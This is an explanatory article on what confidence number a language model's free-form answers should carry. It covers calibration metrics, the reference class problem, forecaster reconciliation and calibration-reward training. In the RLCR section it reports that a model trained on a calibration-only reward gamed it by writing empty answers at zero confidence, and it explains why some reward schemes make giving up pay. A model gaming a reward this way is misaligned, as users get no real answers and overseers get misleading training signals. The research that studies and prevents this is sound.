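# Gold-standard confidence targets for language models

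## What a confidence target is and why free-form answers lack one

Large language models answer some questions wrongly, and a wrong answer usually reads as fluently as a right one. Researchers therefore try to attach a confidence to each answer, a number between 0 and 1 or a percentage that indicates how far a reader should rely on it. They have several ways of getting this number, but they disagree on what it should be when the answer is free-form, meaning that the model writes it in its own words instead of picking it from a list of options.

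### Signals and targets

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next step. Researchers call this drawing sampling, and because of it the same question can get different answers on different runs. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025), in *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation*, write as

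$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The product shrinks fast. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.98, has a probability of only about 0.13.

A confidence signal is any number that people read as a model's confidence, such as that product or a percentage that the model states in words. The confidence target is the quantity that the signal should equal. For a thermometer, the signal is the reading and the target is the temperature of the room.

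The probability a model assigns to an answer can differ from the probability that the answer is correct. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematical questions, uses the probability that the answer is correct as its target and builds its signals from token probabilities. It points out that a model that makes a mistake in its working may then write the wrong final answer with high probability, because that answer follows from the mistake.

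The same signal can also have different targets. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained models to state a percentage twice, once before working on a problem and once after answering it. The target for the first percentage was the pass rate, which is the fraction of the model's repeated answers to that question that a grader (a person, a program or another model) accepts. The target for the second was the verdict on the single answer just given, 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If a model solves a problem in 12 of 16 attempts, the first target is 0.75 on every attempt, while the second is 1 on the twelve correct attempts and 0 on the other four. A reader who sees only "75%" cannot tell whether it estimates the pass rate or the chance that this particular answer is correct.

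### Why classification seemed to have a target

The usual tools for judging confidence come from classification, where a model chooses from a fixed list. Given a photograph, a classifier might assign 0.90 to "cat", 0.07 to "fox" and 0.03 to "dog". Its confidence is the probability of the option it chooses, here 0.90. Hu, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) that this confidence is easy to get because the list is short and the model gives every option a probability. A person has labelled each photograph, so every choice is either right or wrong.

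With those two ingredients one can define calibration. A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct:

$$\Pr(c = 1 \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows ten invented answers from a model that uses only three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
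|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after one has sorted the answers into bins by confidence. Each bin $B_m$ counts in proportion to its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

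For the ten answers, with one bin per row, this is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.14. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, averaged over all answers without binning. A correct answer at 0.9 contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a wrong one at 0.9 contributes 0.81. The squared errors in the table add up to 1.96, so the Brier score is 0.196, and again lower is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes.

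AUROC instead measures discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The table has five correct and five wrong answers, which make 25 correct-wrong pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 16 pairs and ties in 7, so the AUROC is 19.5 out of 25, or 0.78. Confidence unrelated to correctness would score about 0.5.

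Judging a signal takes more than one of these measures. Suppose the model had stated 0.5 for all ten answers. Half of them are correct, so its ECE would fall to a perfect 0. But its Brier score would worsen to 0.25, and its AUROC would drop to 0.5 because the number no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. Finlay and colleagues warn against relying on ECE alone for this reason. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) adds that a model can earn a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it writes.

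All three measures need $c$, the verdict of right or wrong, and even in classification that verdict can be less certain than it looks. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) used a dataset in which 100 people had judged whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. People often disagreed, and the standard practice is to treat the majority's choice as the correct label. Under that practice, an ideal classifier whose probabilities equal the shares of the vote had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary trained classifier, had a better ECE of 0.14, although it matched the majority only 74% of the time.

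If 60 of 100 people choose an option, the ideal classifier gives that option a probability of 0.6. But the majority label counts the option as correct every time, so expected calibration error (ECE) shows a gap of 0.4. Classification therefore had a confidence target to the extent that people accepted a single label as the truth. This convention is harmless for photographs of cats, but when people really disagree about a sentence, it penalises the classifier that matches their judgements exactly.

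### What free-form answers add

A free-form answer comes with neither a list of options nor a ready-made label. In *When to Trust LLMs*, Tao, Yao and colleagues (2024) wrote that such answers lack a "gold standard for confidence that directly reflects response quality", whereas in classification, labels serve this purpose. They criticized existing methods for relying on rules of thumb, such as the assumption that a model's repeated answers will agree when they are good. They instead trained models to state higher confidence for answers that a separate model had scored higher.

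They also reported ECE, though, which requires a verdict on each answer, so they had GPT-4 compare each answer with a reference answer. Anyone can produce a target this way by choosing a grader, but different graders and different ways of counting produce different targets, and nobody has established which is right. The phrase "response quality" already suggests one candidate, quality, which differs from correctness because a correct answer can be poor and a good one can contain a mistake.

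Free-form answers lack a confidence target partly because one answer can be worded in many ways. "The bracing was too weak" and "weak bracing brought it down" mean the same, but the model assigns each string its own probability. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) therefore predicts that the probability of a single wording will understate confidence in the answer. Correcting this would require adding up the probabilities of every string with the same meaning, and no one can list them all, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of just 20 tokens. Researchers can instead sample a few dozen answers and group them by meaning. Hu and colleagues consider such workarounds usable, but add that their reliability still depends on how one defines the target.

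Grouping by meaning does not help when a question has several right answers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares two questions about headache drugs, each of which a model answers correctly 18 times out of 20. Asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, the model gives acetaminophen all 18 times, so its confidence, measured as the share of matching answers, is 0.9. Asked for an over-the-counter drug to take for a headache, it gives acetaminophen 6 times and ibuprofen 12 times. Both answers are right, but the measured confidence in acetaminophen drops to 0.3.

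The pattern held in tests of language models on 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. As the number of correct answers increased from one to six, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B rose from 48.0% to 61.7%. Its average confidence by agreement, which most people would want to track accuracy, fell from 51.3% to 35.9%.

Longer answers can also be partly right and partly wrong. *Fact-Level Confidence Calibration and Self-Correction* (2024) scores each fact separately, weighted by its relevance to the question, on the grounds that a single verdict and a single confidence are unreasonable for a response with several facts. *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (2024) keeps one judgement per answer but allows intermediate values, for instance on a scale from 0 to 5.

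The measures defined above can be extended to answers that are partly right. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) replaces the 0 or 1 in ECE and the Brier score with a fraction, such as the share of tests that the model's code passes. The formulas hardly change, but a confidence of 70% now means the expected share of tests passed, not the chance of being right. A program that always passes seven tests in ten scores 70%, even though there is no uncertainty about its result. Flores and colleagues write that calibration is well defined when the outcome is right or wrong, but that graded outcomes need more work.

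### One answer, six candidate targets

Informed people may also disagree about the right answer. The fall of the Tay Bridge is an example of this and of the other complications.

The bridge carried trains over the Firth of Tay to Dundee, in Scotland. It opened to passengers on 1 June 1878 and fell in a gale on 28 December 1879, with a train and 74 or 75 people on it, according to the official reports of 1880, which Jacqueline Banerjee excerpts for the Victorian Web. The inquiry found that the cross-bracing of the piers and its fastenings were too weak for the gale, according to *Court of Inquiry Findings*, a page on a website about the disaster. The inquiry's chairman, Henry Rothery, also blamed poor construction and maintenance in a separate report.

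Later accounts differ on how much each cause contributed. The Open University's *Myths persist* calls it a myth that wind alone brought the bridge down. Another page from the same teaching unit, *5.13 Conclusion of the BoT enquiry*, stresses that braces had worked loose over time and that the cast-iron lugs, the projections that held the braces, broke under the load. Others have blamed metal fatigue, but Banerjee reports that two engineers writing in 2004 found the evidence for it weak.

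Now suppose that someone asks a language model why the bridge fell. The history above is real, but the model's answer and all the figures that follow are invented. The answer makes five claims:

- Thomas Bouch designed the bridge.
- It fell on 28 December 1879.
- A passenger train was crossing it at the time.
- The cross-bracing of its piers was too weak for the gale.
- It had been open for three years.

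The first four are right. The last is wrong, because the bridge had been open for nearly nineteen months. The model states a confidence of 90%.

The person then asks the model the same question 20 more times. In 14 of the new answers, the main cause is again the weak cross-bracing. A lenient grader, who checks only the cause, accepts those 14 and three more that give the broken lugs as the cause, for a total of 17. A strict grader, who rejects any answer containing a false claim, accepts 9. These results bring the number of possible targets for the stated 90% to six.

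| Candidate target | Value | The stated 0.90 is |
|---|---|---|
| Strict grader's verdict on the original answer | 0 | 0.90 too high |
| Lenient grader's verdict on the original answer | 1 | 0.10 too low |
| Share of the answer's claims that are right | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.10 too high |
| Agreement rate: repeated answers with the same main cause | 14/20 = 0.70 | 0.20 too high |
| Pass rate with the lenient grader | 17/20 = 0.85 | 0.05 too high |
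| Pass rate with the strict grader | 9/20 = 0.45 | 0.45 too high |

Both graders would accept that four of the claims about the bridge are true and one is false. They differ only over what the question required. Real graders also make mistakes. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) found that a program that accepts only exact matches with a reference answer rejected 42% of the correct answers.

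Five views compete over what the model's number should have been.

- Confidence should equal the chance of a correct answer, which makes the verdicts and pass rates the figures to look at, once somebody has settled on a grader.
- On another view it should equal the agreement among the model's own answers, here 0.70, and no grader is necessary.
- Those who want confidence to track how good the answer is would put it near 0.80 if the share of true claims is their measure of quality.
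- Confidence should report what the model believes, its credence (degree of belief) if it has any, and that might match none of the six figures.
- Confidence should serve the reader's decision, an idea that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies by telling the model in advance how confident it must be before it answers at all.

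## Why the right confidence for a single answer cannot be observed

Even if everyone agreed to use the strict grader, that would not determine the target confidence for an answer. Under that grader, every answer is either right or wrong, and the answer about the Tay Bridge is wrong. This doesn't show that the stated 90% was a mistake, because someone who says 90% expects to be wrong one time in ten, and this may have been that time. A single outcome can refute only a confidence of 0 or 1. Checking any number in between requires looking at how often other answers were right, and therefore deciding which other answers to count.

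### Many groups, many rates

The Tay Bridge answer belongs to several groups. The table gives invented results for four of them, all using the same model and the strict grader.

| Group containing the answer | Answers | Accepted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about nineteenth-century history | 400 | 328 | 0.82 |
| Answers with a stated confidence of 90% | 500 | 380 | 0.76 |
| Explanations of why a structure failed | 150 | 93 | 0.62 |
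| Answers that work out a length of time | 250 | 110 | 0.44 |

Every rate in the table is a correct measurement, yet they give confidences from 0.44 to 0.82 for the same answer. A narrower group seems to provide better evidence because its members are more similar to the answer, but each added condition can shrink the group. Perhaps three answers meet all four conditions. If the answer must also be about the Tay Bridge, only the original remains, and the group's success rate is 0.

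A reference class is the group whose success rate is used as the probability for a single case. The difficulty of choosing that group is called the reference class problem, and it goes back to the philosophers John Venn and Hans Reichenbach. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it affects every major interpretation of probability. The philosopher Lily Hu (2024) notes in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that Hájek also saw little prospect of a theory that identifies the right classes.

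The same problem arises in court. Chang, Diana and Tolbert (2024), in *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference*, recount the case of Charles Shonubi, whom officers caught at John F. Kennedy International Airport in New York with 103 balloons of heroin in his digestive tract. His sentence depended on the total amount he had smuggled over possibly eight trips. A government statistician estimated that total using data on other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport between September 1990 and December 1991. But Shonubi was also a toll booth operator who lived in New Jersey, and an estimate based on smugglers from New Jersey might have been different.

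### From groups to individuals and back

In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2014) distinguishes two ways of connecting a group's rate with one member's probability. The first goes from group to individual, by measuring the rate in a group and assigning it to each member. This leads to the reference class problem, and Dawid concludes that there is no entirely satisfactory way to do it.

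The second approach goes from individual to group. It starts with a forecast for each case, from any source, and derives what the forecasts imply for groups. If the forecasts average 0.8 over a large group but only 60% of its members succeed, the forecasts are wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) applies this kind of test to groups of answers with similar confidence.

Dawid finds that if forecasts must pass this test on a rich enough collection of groups, the individual values become essentially unique. However, those values depend on the chosen body of information, and typically no one can compute them. They are also unique only in the limit of infinite data. On any finite set of cases, two forecasters can both pass the test and still disagree substantially.

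### Rain that chance decides and rain fixed in advance

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, show with a toy example why outcomes alone cannot reveal an individual probability. They describe two possible worlds:

- In the first, the chance of rain is one half every day.
- In the second, God chose a random set of days before the start of time. Rain is certain on those days and impossible on all others.

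Any record of one week, such as rain on Monday and Thursday only, has a probability of (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128, in the first world. It has the same probability in the second world, because God was equally likely to choose any set of days. The same holds for records of any length, so no record is evidence for one world over the other. Yet the right forecast for that Monday is 0.5 in the first world and 1 in the second.

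We can still compare forecasters by their scores. Someone who says 0.5 every day has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. If another forecaster scores lower on days that neither has seen before, the first has to accept that 0.5 was not the true probability every day.

### Making two forecasters agree

Roth and colleagues turn this kind of comparison into a procedure. It starts with two forecasters, $f_1$ and $f_2$, that each give a probability for every case. For a language model, these could be two ways of attaching confidence to the same answers, one based on token probabilities and one on stated percentages. The user chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ for the difference between the two forecasts, and the share $\alpha$ of cases in which the difference may exceed $\varepsilon$.

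1. Find all the cases on which the forecasts differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If they make up less than $\alpha$ of the total, stop.
2. Divide them into cases where $f_1$ is higher and cases where $f_2$ is higher.
3. For each group, compare both forecasters' averages with the measured success rate. The two averages are more than $\varepsilon$ apart, so at least one of them must miss the measured rate by $\varepsilon/2$ or more.
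4. Find the forecaster and group with the worst mismatch, which is the squared gap times the group's share of all cases. Shift that forecaster's numbers for the whole group by the size of the gap.
5. Go back to step 1.

Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the two forecasters differ by more than this on 200 of 1,000 graded answers. The figures are invented.

| Group | Answers | Average of $f_1$ | Average of $f_2$ | Success rate |
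|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ higher | 120 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| $f_2$ higher | 80 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The worst mismatch is in the first row, where $f_1$ is 0.25 too high on 12% of the answers. The procedure lowers $f_1$ by 0.25 on all 120 of them, which improves its Brier score by exactly 0.12 × 0.25² = 0.0075. Then the next round begins.

Every round improves one of the Brier scores by at least $\alpha\varepsilon^2/16$, after allowing for some rounding in the full version. Since no Brier score can fall below 0, the procedure must stop within

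$$\frac{16\,(B_1 + B_2)}{\alpha\,\varepsilon^2}$$

rounds, where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the starting scores.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, estimate that it takes 800 rounds and about 34,000 cases to make two forecasters with Brier scores of at most 0.1 agree to within 0.05 on 95% of cases. These figures leave out constant factors, and the formula above allows as many as 25,600 rounds, which a computer can easily run. Getting the 34,000 graded answers would be harder, especially if people do the grading, and neither forecaster can have been trained on them.

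The procedure guarantees that the forecasters end up agreeing on almost all cases and that neither becomes less accurate. As Roth and colleagues stress, it does not guarantee that they are right. Two forecasters who both say 0.5 every day already agree, so the procedure stops at once, even in the world where God fixed the weather.

The paper also discusses Kasey, an imagined person in the last 1% of cases, on whom the two forecasters still disagree. Its result gives no information about Kasey's true probability. It guarantees only that there are few such people, so an institution could afford to send their cases to a panel of experts.

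Researchers disagree about how much this procedure achieves. Chang and colleagues say it solves the reference class problem, because they regard choosing between reference classes as equivalent to choosing between equally accurate models. Roth and Tolbert argue that data can prevent widespread disagreement between models, but that the problem remains for each individual prediction. The mathematics supports only this weaker claim, since two forecasters can agree on a number for Kasey without either having found the right group for him.

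### Whether calibration gives one score a meaning

Calibrating a model separately within many groups may not avoid the problem. Hu argues that a score can be calibrated within each group without meaning the same thing in all of them. By this reasoning, even if a model's 90% is right nine times in ten for both medical and legal questions, 90% need not mean the same thing in both. Hu writes about the fairness of risk scores for people, but her argument also applies to answers because it depends only on each case belonging to several groups.

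Her main example is Emily, a white woman aged 20 with a risk score of 8 out of 10. The scores are calibrated by race and by age, but not by sex. Among people who scored 8, the outcome occurs at these rates:

| Group containing Emily | Rate |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| People aged 20 | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

Calibration by race and age suggests reading Emily's 8 as 80%, but it does not show that race and age are the groups that matter for her. Checking more groups does not solve this, because only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group. Any other predictor's errors can be collected into a group of their own. For example, all the wrong answers that a model gave 90% confidence form a group with a success rate of 0.

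Hu accepts that calibration across more groups may make predictions more accurate, but denies that this settles what one person's score means. If someone had a general method for finding the right group, they could look up its rate directly and would not need calibration to interpret the score.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that choose from set options, concludes that confidence "does not certify any single case", even when it is reliable across a group of answers. When one of the models had a confidence of 0.97 or more, it made 6 errors in 819 answers in Portuguese and 5 in 862 in English. Both error rates are below 1 in 100, better than the 3 in 100 that a confidence of 0.97 allows, but the confidence could not show which answers were wrong.

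Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, replies that no true individual probability exists. On his account, every probability comes from a prediction method, which combines a choice of which features of the case to consider with a rule that turns them into a number. The actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, presumably from data on women with the same gene mutation. Höltgen thinks she was right to call this her own risk, provided one understands that another method could have given a different number.

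He concludes that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". Different methods can be calibrated on different sets of cases, and people can choose a method that suits the sets they care about. He thinks the purpose of a probability is to predict how many events in a set will occur. One hundred forecasts of 0.6 do this well if about 60 of the events happen, whichever 60 they are.

Neither Hu nor Höltgen thinks that calibration can uncover one true number for a single case, but they disagree about whether anything is missing without such a number. Höltgen's position seems adequate for a company that handles a million answers, because the company needs to know how many will be wrong. It offers less to someone with a single answer about a medicine. Höltgen says that calibration is too much to hope for when there are only a few serious decisions, such as choices of cancer treatment,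 though a good record still gives some reason to trust the number.

If he is right, a proposed confidence target is incomplete until its supporters say on which set of answers the numbers should be calibrated.

### Asking the same question again

It helps that anyone can ask a language model the same question a thousand times, whereas each day's weather happens only once.

Asking a model each question many times can distinguish two cases that resemble the two worlds of rain. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right. It might have an even chance on each question, or it might always get half of them right and the other half wrong. Asking each question once can't show which is true. If every question is asked 20 times, the second model scores 0 or 20 on each, whereas a model with an even chance gets all 20 right on a given question only about once in a million tries.

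So the pass rate of a question is observable. The strict grader passed 9 of 20 answers to the Tay Bridge question, a rate of 0.45. With 20 answers the standard error is about 0.11, but more answers would make the estimate as precise as we like. We can't reach that precision for the chance of rain on a particular Monday, however much weather data we collect.

However, the pass rate is still the success rate of a group, made up of the answers this model would give to this wording under these settings. One setting is temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. Suppose a question has a one-word answer, and at a temperature of 1 the model gives the right word with probability 0.7 and a wrong one with probability 0.3. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so the pass rate rises to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09),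 or 0.84. At a temperature of 2 it drops to 0.60, and near 0 it approaches 1, although the model itself has not changed.

The wording of the prompt and the answer can also affect a model's probabilities. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) adds up the probabilities of phrases that mean the same thing, such as two ways of calling a case urgent. According to the paper, these totals may still depend on how the prompt presents the evidence, even though the probability that the evidence supports stays the same.

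A pass rate is therefore a measure of confidence in a question, under certain settings. Confidence in an answer is something else. If $c(x, y)$ is the verdict on answer $y$ to question $x$, then

$$\text{pass rate}(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, c(x, y)$$

The only randomness in this formula comes from $p(y \mid x)$, which determines how likely the model is to write each answer. Once the model has written an answer, only $c$ remains, and it is either 0 or 1. The "three years" in the answer about the Tay Bridge is wrong no matter how often the model would have avoided the mistake on other runs.

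A number like 0.45 can still describe the uncertainty of someone who has read the answer. But it then needs a new basis, such as the success rate of similar answers, which brings back the reference class problem. Giving 0.45 to all 20 repeated answers about the bridge would not separate the nine good ones from the eleven bad ones.

Finlay and colleagues set different targets for the percentages a model states before and after the work, and point out that the two can draw on different information. The first can be based only on the question, while the second can also reflect the working and the answer itself, including a suspicious "three years". A training label built from the pass rate leaves out that extra information when it is attached to a finished answer.

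### When users' questions change

Reconciliation could be useful for language models because developers often have several confidence signals for the same answers. Its guarantees apply to the population from which the graded sample came. Roth and colleagues assume that this sample represents the people or cases of interest. They note that if it does not, forecasters who agree on 99% of the sampled population may disagree about many other people or cases.

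Users' questions change with the news, the school year and the arrival of new customers. Suppose two signals still disagree about tax questions, which make up 1% of the sample. If tax questions rise to 20% of traffic before a filing deadline, the signals may disagree on a fifth of all answers.

The corrections can also become harmful. In the example above, the procedure lowered $f_1$ by 0.25 on a group of answers with a success rate of 0.55. If easier questions later raise that group's success rate to 0.80, the original $f_1$ will be right on average and the corrected one will be 0.25 too low.

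A good record is reassuring only if future cases come from the same population as past ones. Within a single population, Höltgen calculates that if a method's forecasts are off by 0.2 on average, fewer than 0.4% of samples of 500 cases would make the error look smaller than 0.05. Roth and colleagues describe a way to reuse one set of data for a very large number of challenges to a model. This reduces the grading needed, but the data still represent the old questions.

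Other procedures can keep forecasts calibrated on any sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent chooses. They update on each outcome as it arrives, so using them for language models would require someone to keep grading answers. Höltgen adds that such procedures often end up forecasting something close to the overall success rate, which does little to distinguish one answer from another. For a service whose questions keep changing, the practical course is to grade a fresh sample regularly and rerun the reconciliation.

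## The view that confidence should equal the chance of a correct answer

Most researchers who train language models to state a confidence want it to equal the probability that the answer is correct. On this view, about eight in ten of the answers given with 80% confidence should be right.

Confidence that equals the chance of a correct answer is easy to use. Someone who receives 100 answers at 80% confidence can expect about 20 mistakes and decide whether that is too many. This confidence doesn't depend on how many ways an answer can be worded or how many right answers a question has. A model that gets each of the two headache questions right 18 times out of 20 should average 0.9 confidence on both, even though it splits its answers to one of them between two drugs.

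The view is also practical because nobody has to decide what the confidence in any single answer should have been. Training only requires each answer to be marked right or wrong, and for some tasks a program can mark millions of answers. With a suitable scoring formula, a model gets the best average score by stating its true success rate. Before researchers trained models this way, they measured success rates and used them as labels.

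### Labels from success rates

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence as a percentage after answering an arithmetic question. They sorted the questions by operation and number of digits, collected GPT-3's answers to 100 questions of each type, and labelled every answer with the accuracy for its type. If GPT-3 got 30 of 100 two-digit multiplications right, all 100 answers were labelled 30%. The reference class was the type of question. Lin and colleagues recognised that "10 × 10 = 100" might therefore get a low label, because GPT-3 does badly on most two-digit multiplications.

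GPT-3 was trained to state its confidence on addition and subtraction only, then tested on questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. Its median accuracy was 21% on the training questions and 65% on these test questions, so it had to raise its confidence to stay calibrated. On the test questions, its stated percentages had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), against 0.374 for token probabilities and 0.341 for stating the same number every time. But on multiplication and division, its stated percentages scored 0.155, no better than stating the same number every time (0.153) and worse than token probabilities (0.104).

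Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, narrowed the reference class to a single question. They sampled 30 answers to each question and counted the right ones. They trained the model to predict this pass rate from the question alone, and called its prediction P(IK), for the probability that "I know". If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so the prediction that best fitted the 30 copies was 0.67.

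The largest model's predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions, but they transferred poorly to other tasks. With training on trivia alone, the AUROC was 0.864 on trivia and 0.606 on a task that asks for the last word of a passage. Adding that task and two others to the training raised the last-word AUROC to 0.853. P(IK) also rose when the model was given helpful information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question.

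The name P(IK) can mislead because the target is the chance of a correct answer, whether or not the model knows the answer. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number, one that is not prime, between 1 and 100. A model that picks at random will be right about three times in four, so on this view its confidence should be 0.75 even if it doesn't know what a composite number is.

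Researchers still use this label. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) estimates P(IK) from 20 answers per question, so each estimate can take one of 21 values. But Lin and colleagues already thought that rewards based on a proper scoring rule would be more principled than their own labels. Finlay and colleagues describe adding such rewards to training as a current trend.

### Why squared error favours the true probability

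These rewards are used in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The Brier score penalizes each answer by $(q - c)^2$, where $q$ is the stated confidence and $c$ is the verdict.

Suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The penalty is $(1-q)^2$ with probability $p$ and $q^2$ with probability $1-p$, so the expected penalty is

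$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = q^2 - 2pq + p = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, and $(q-p)^2$ is zero only when $q = p$. The expected penalty is therefore lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability, which makes the Brier score proper. If $p$ is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.25 for stating 0.9.

Other reasonable-looking penalties fail this test. If the penalty were the distance between $q$ and $c$, its expected value would be $p(1-q) + (1-p)q = p + (1-2p)q$. This is a straight line in $q$, so it is lowest at $q = 0$ or $q = 1$. With $p$ at 0.7, a model would minimize its expected penalty by reporting a confidence of 1.

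The proof assumes that the answer has some probability $p$ of being correct, although a finished answer is either right or wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) accept in a footnote to *Beyond Binary Rewards* that the objective probability is then 0 or 1, but add that a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain. In practice, $p$ is the share of correct answers among those that the model cannot tell apart.

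This gives the scoring rule an advantage over fixed labels. Of the 20 repeated answers about the Tay Bridge, the strict grader accepted nine. If the model could use only the question, it would do best by stating 0.45 each time, for an average penalty of 0.2475. Suppose it could also detect a doubtful date in ten of the answers, and the grader accepted one of those ten and eight of the other ten. Stating 0.1 for the first ten and 0.8 for the other ten would reduce the average penalty to 0.125. The rule rewards the model for using the most informative groups it can detect, whereas the earlier methods fixed the group in advance.

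### Making a better answer always pay

A reward based only on calibration can favor wrong answers as much as correct ones, because the model chooses the answer as well as the confidence. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the best expected reward is $-p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of 0 when $p$ is either 1 or 0. A model can therefore get the maximum reward by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong, which is easy to do. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with this reward as a comparison, its accuracy fell to zero. It wrote empty or trivial answers and gave them a confidence of 0.

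Their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds one point for a right answer:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

A right answer at 0.8 earns 0.96 and a wrong one at 0.8 loses 0.64. The added $c$ does not involve $q$, so the best confidence is still $p$. At that confidence the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This increases with $p$, so switching to an answer that is more likely to be right always raises the expected score. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores 0, and any answer with some chance of being right scores more on average.

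The logarithmic score lacks this property when combined with the same bonus. It is also a proper scoring rule, with a penalty of $-\ln q$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. The best expected reward becomes

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p) = p - H(p)$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when $p$ is 0 or 1 and highest, at 0.69, when $p$ is 0.5. If the model's best answer has a 0.2 chance of being right, an honest attempt earns 0.2 − 0.50, or about −0.30. Writing something surely wrong and stating 0 earns 0, so giving up pays more than trying.

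Doubling the Brier penalty while keeping the bonus at one point causes the same problem. The table shows the best expected reward under each scheme.

| Chance of being right | RLCR | Bonus with doubled Brier penalty | Bonus with logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
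| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Let $f(q)$ be the total reward for a right answer at confidence $q$, and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one. If the reward is proper, the best expected reward changes with $p$, the chance that the answer is correct, at the rate $f(p) - g(p)$. Improving the answer therefore never lowers the best expected reward as long as a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the same confidence. RLCR meets this condition because the difference is $2q$, which is never negative. The logarithmic score does not, since at a confidence of 0.1 a right answer earns 1 + ln 0.1, or −1.30, while a wrong one earns −0.11.

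Damani and colleagues prove that a large enough bonus makes any bounded scoring rule safe. No fixed bonus is enough for the logarithmic rule, because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as $q$ approaches 0. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to bonuses that vary with confidence. It shows that every such safe reward can be built by averaging rewards that have a stated threshold for answering and adding a suitable constant for right and wrong answers.

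### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions so the model would often lack the evidence it needed. The table compares the trained models on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six other datasets.

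| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
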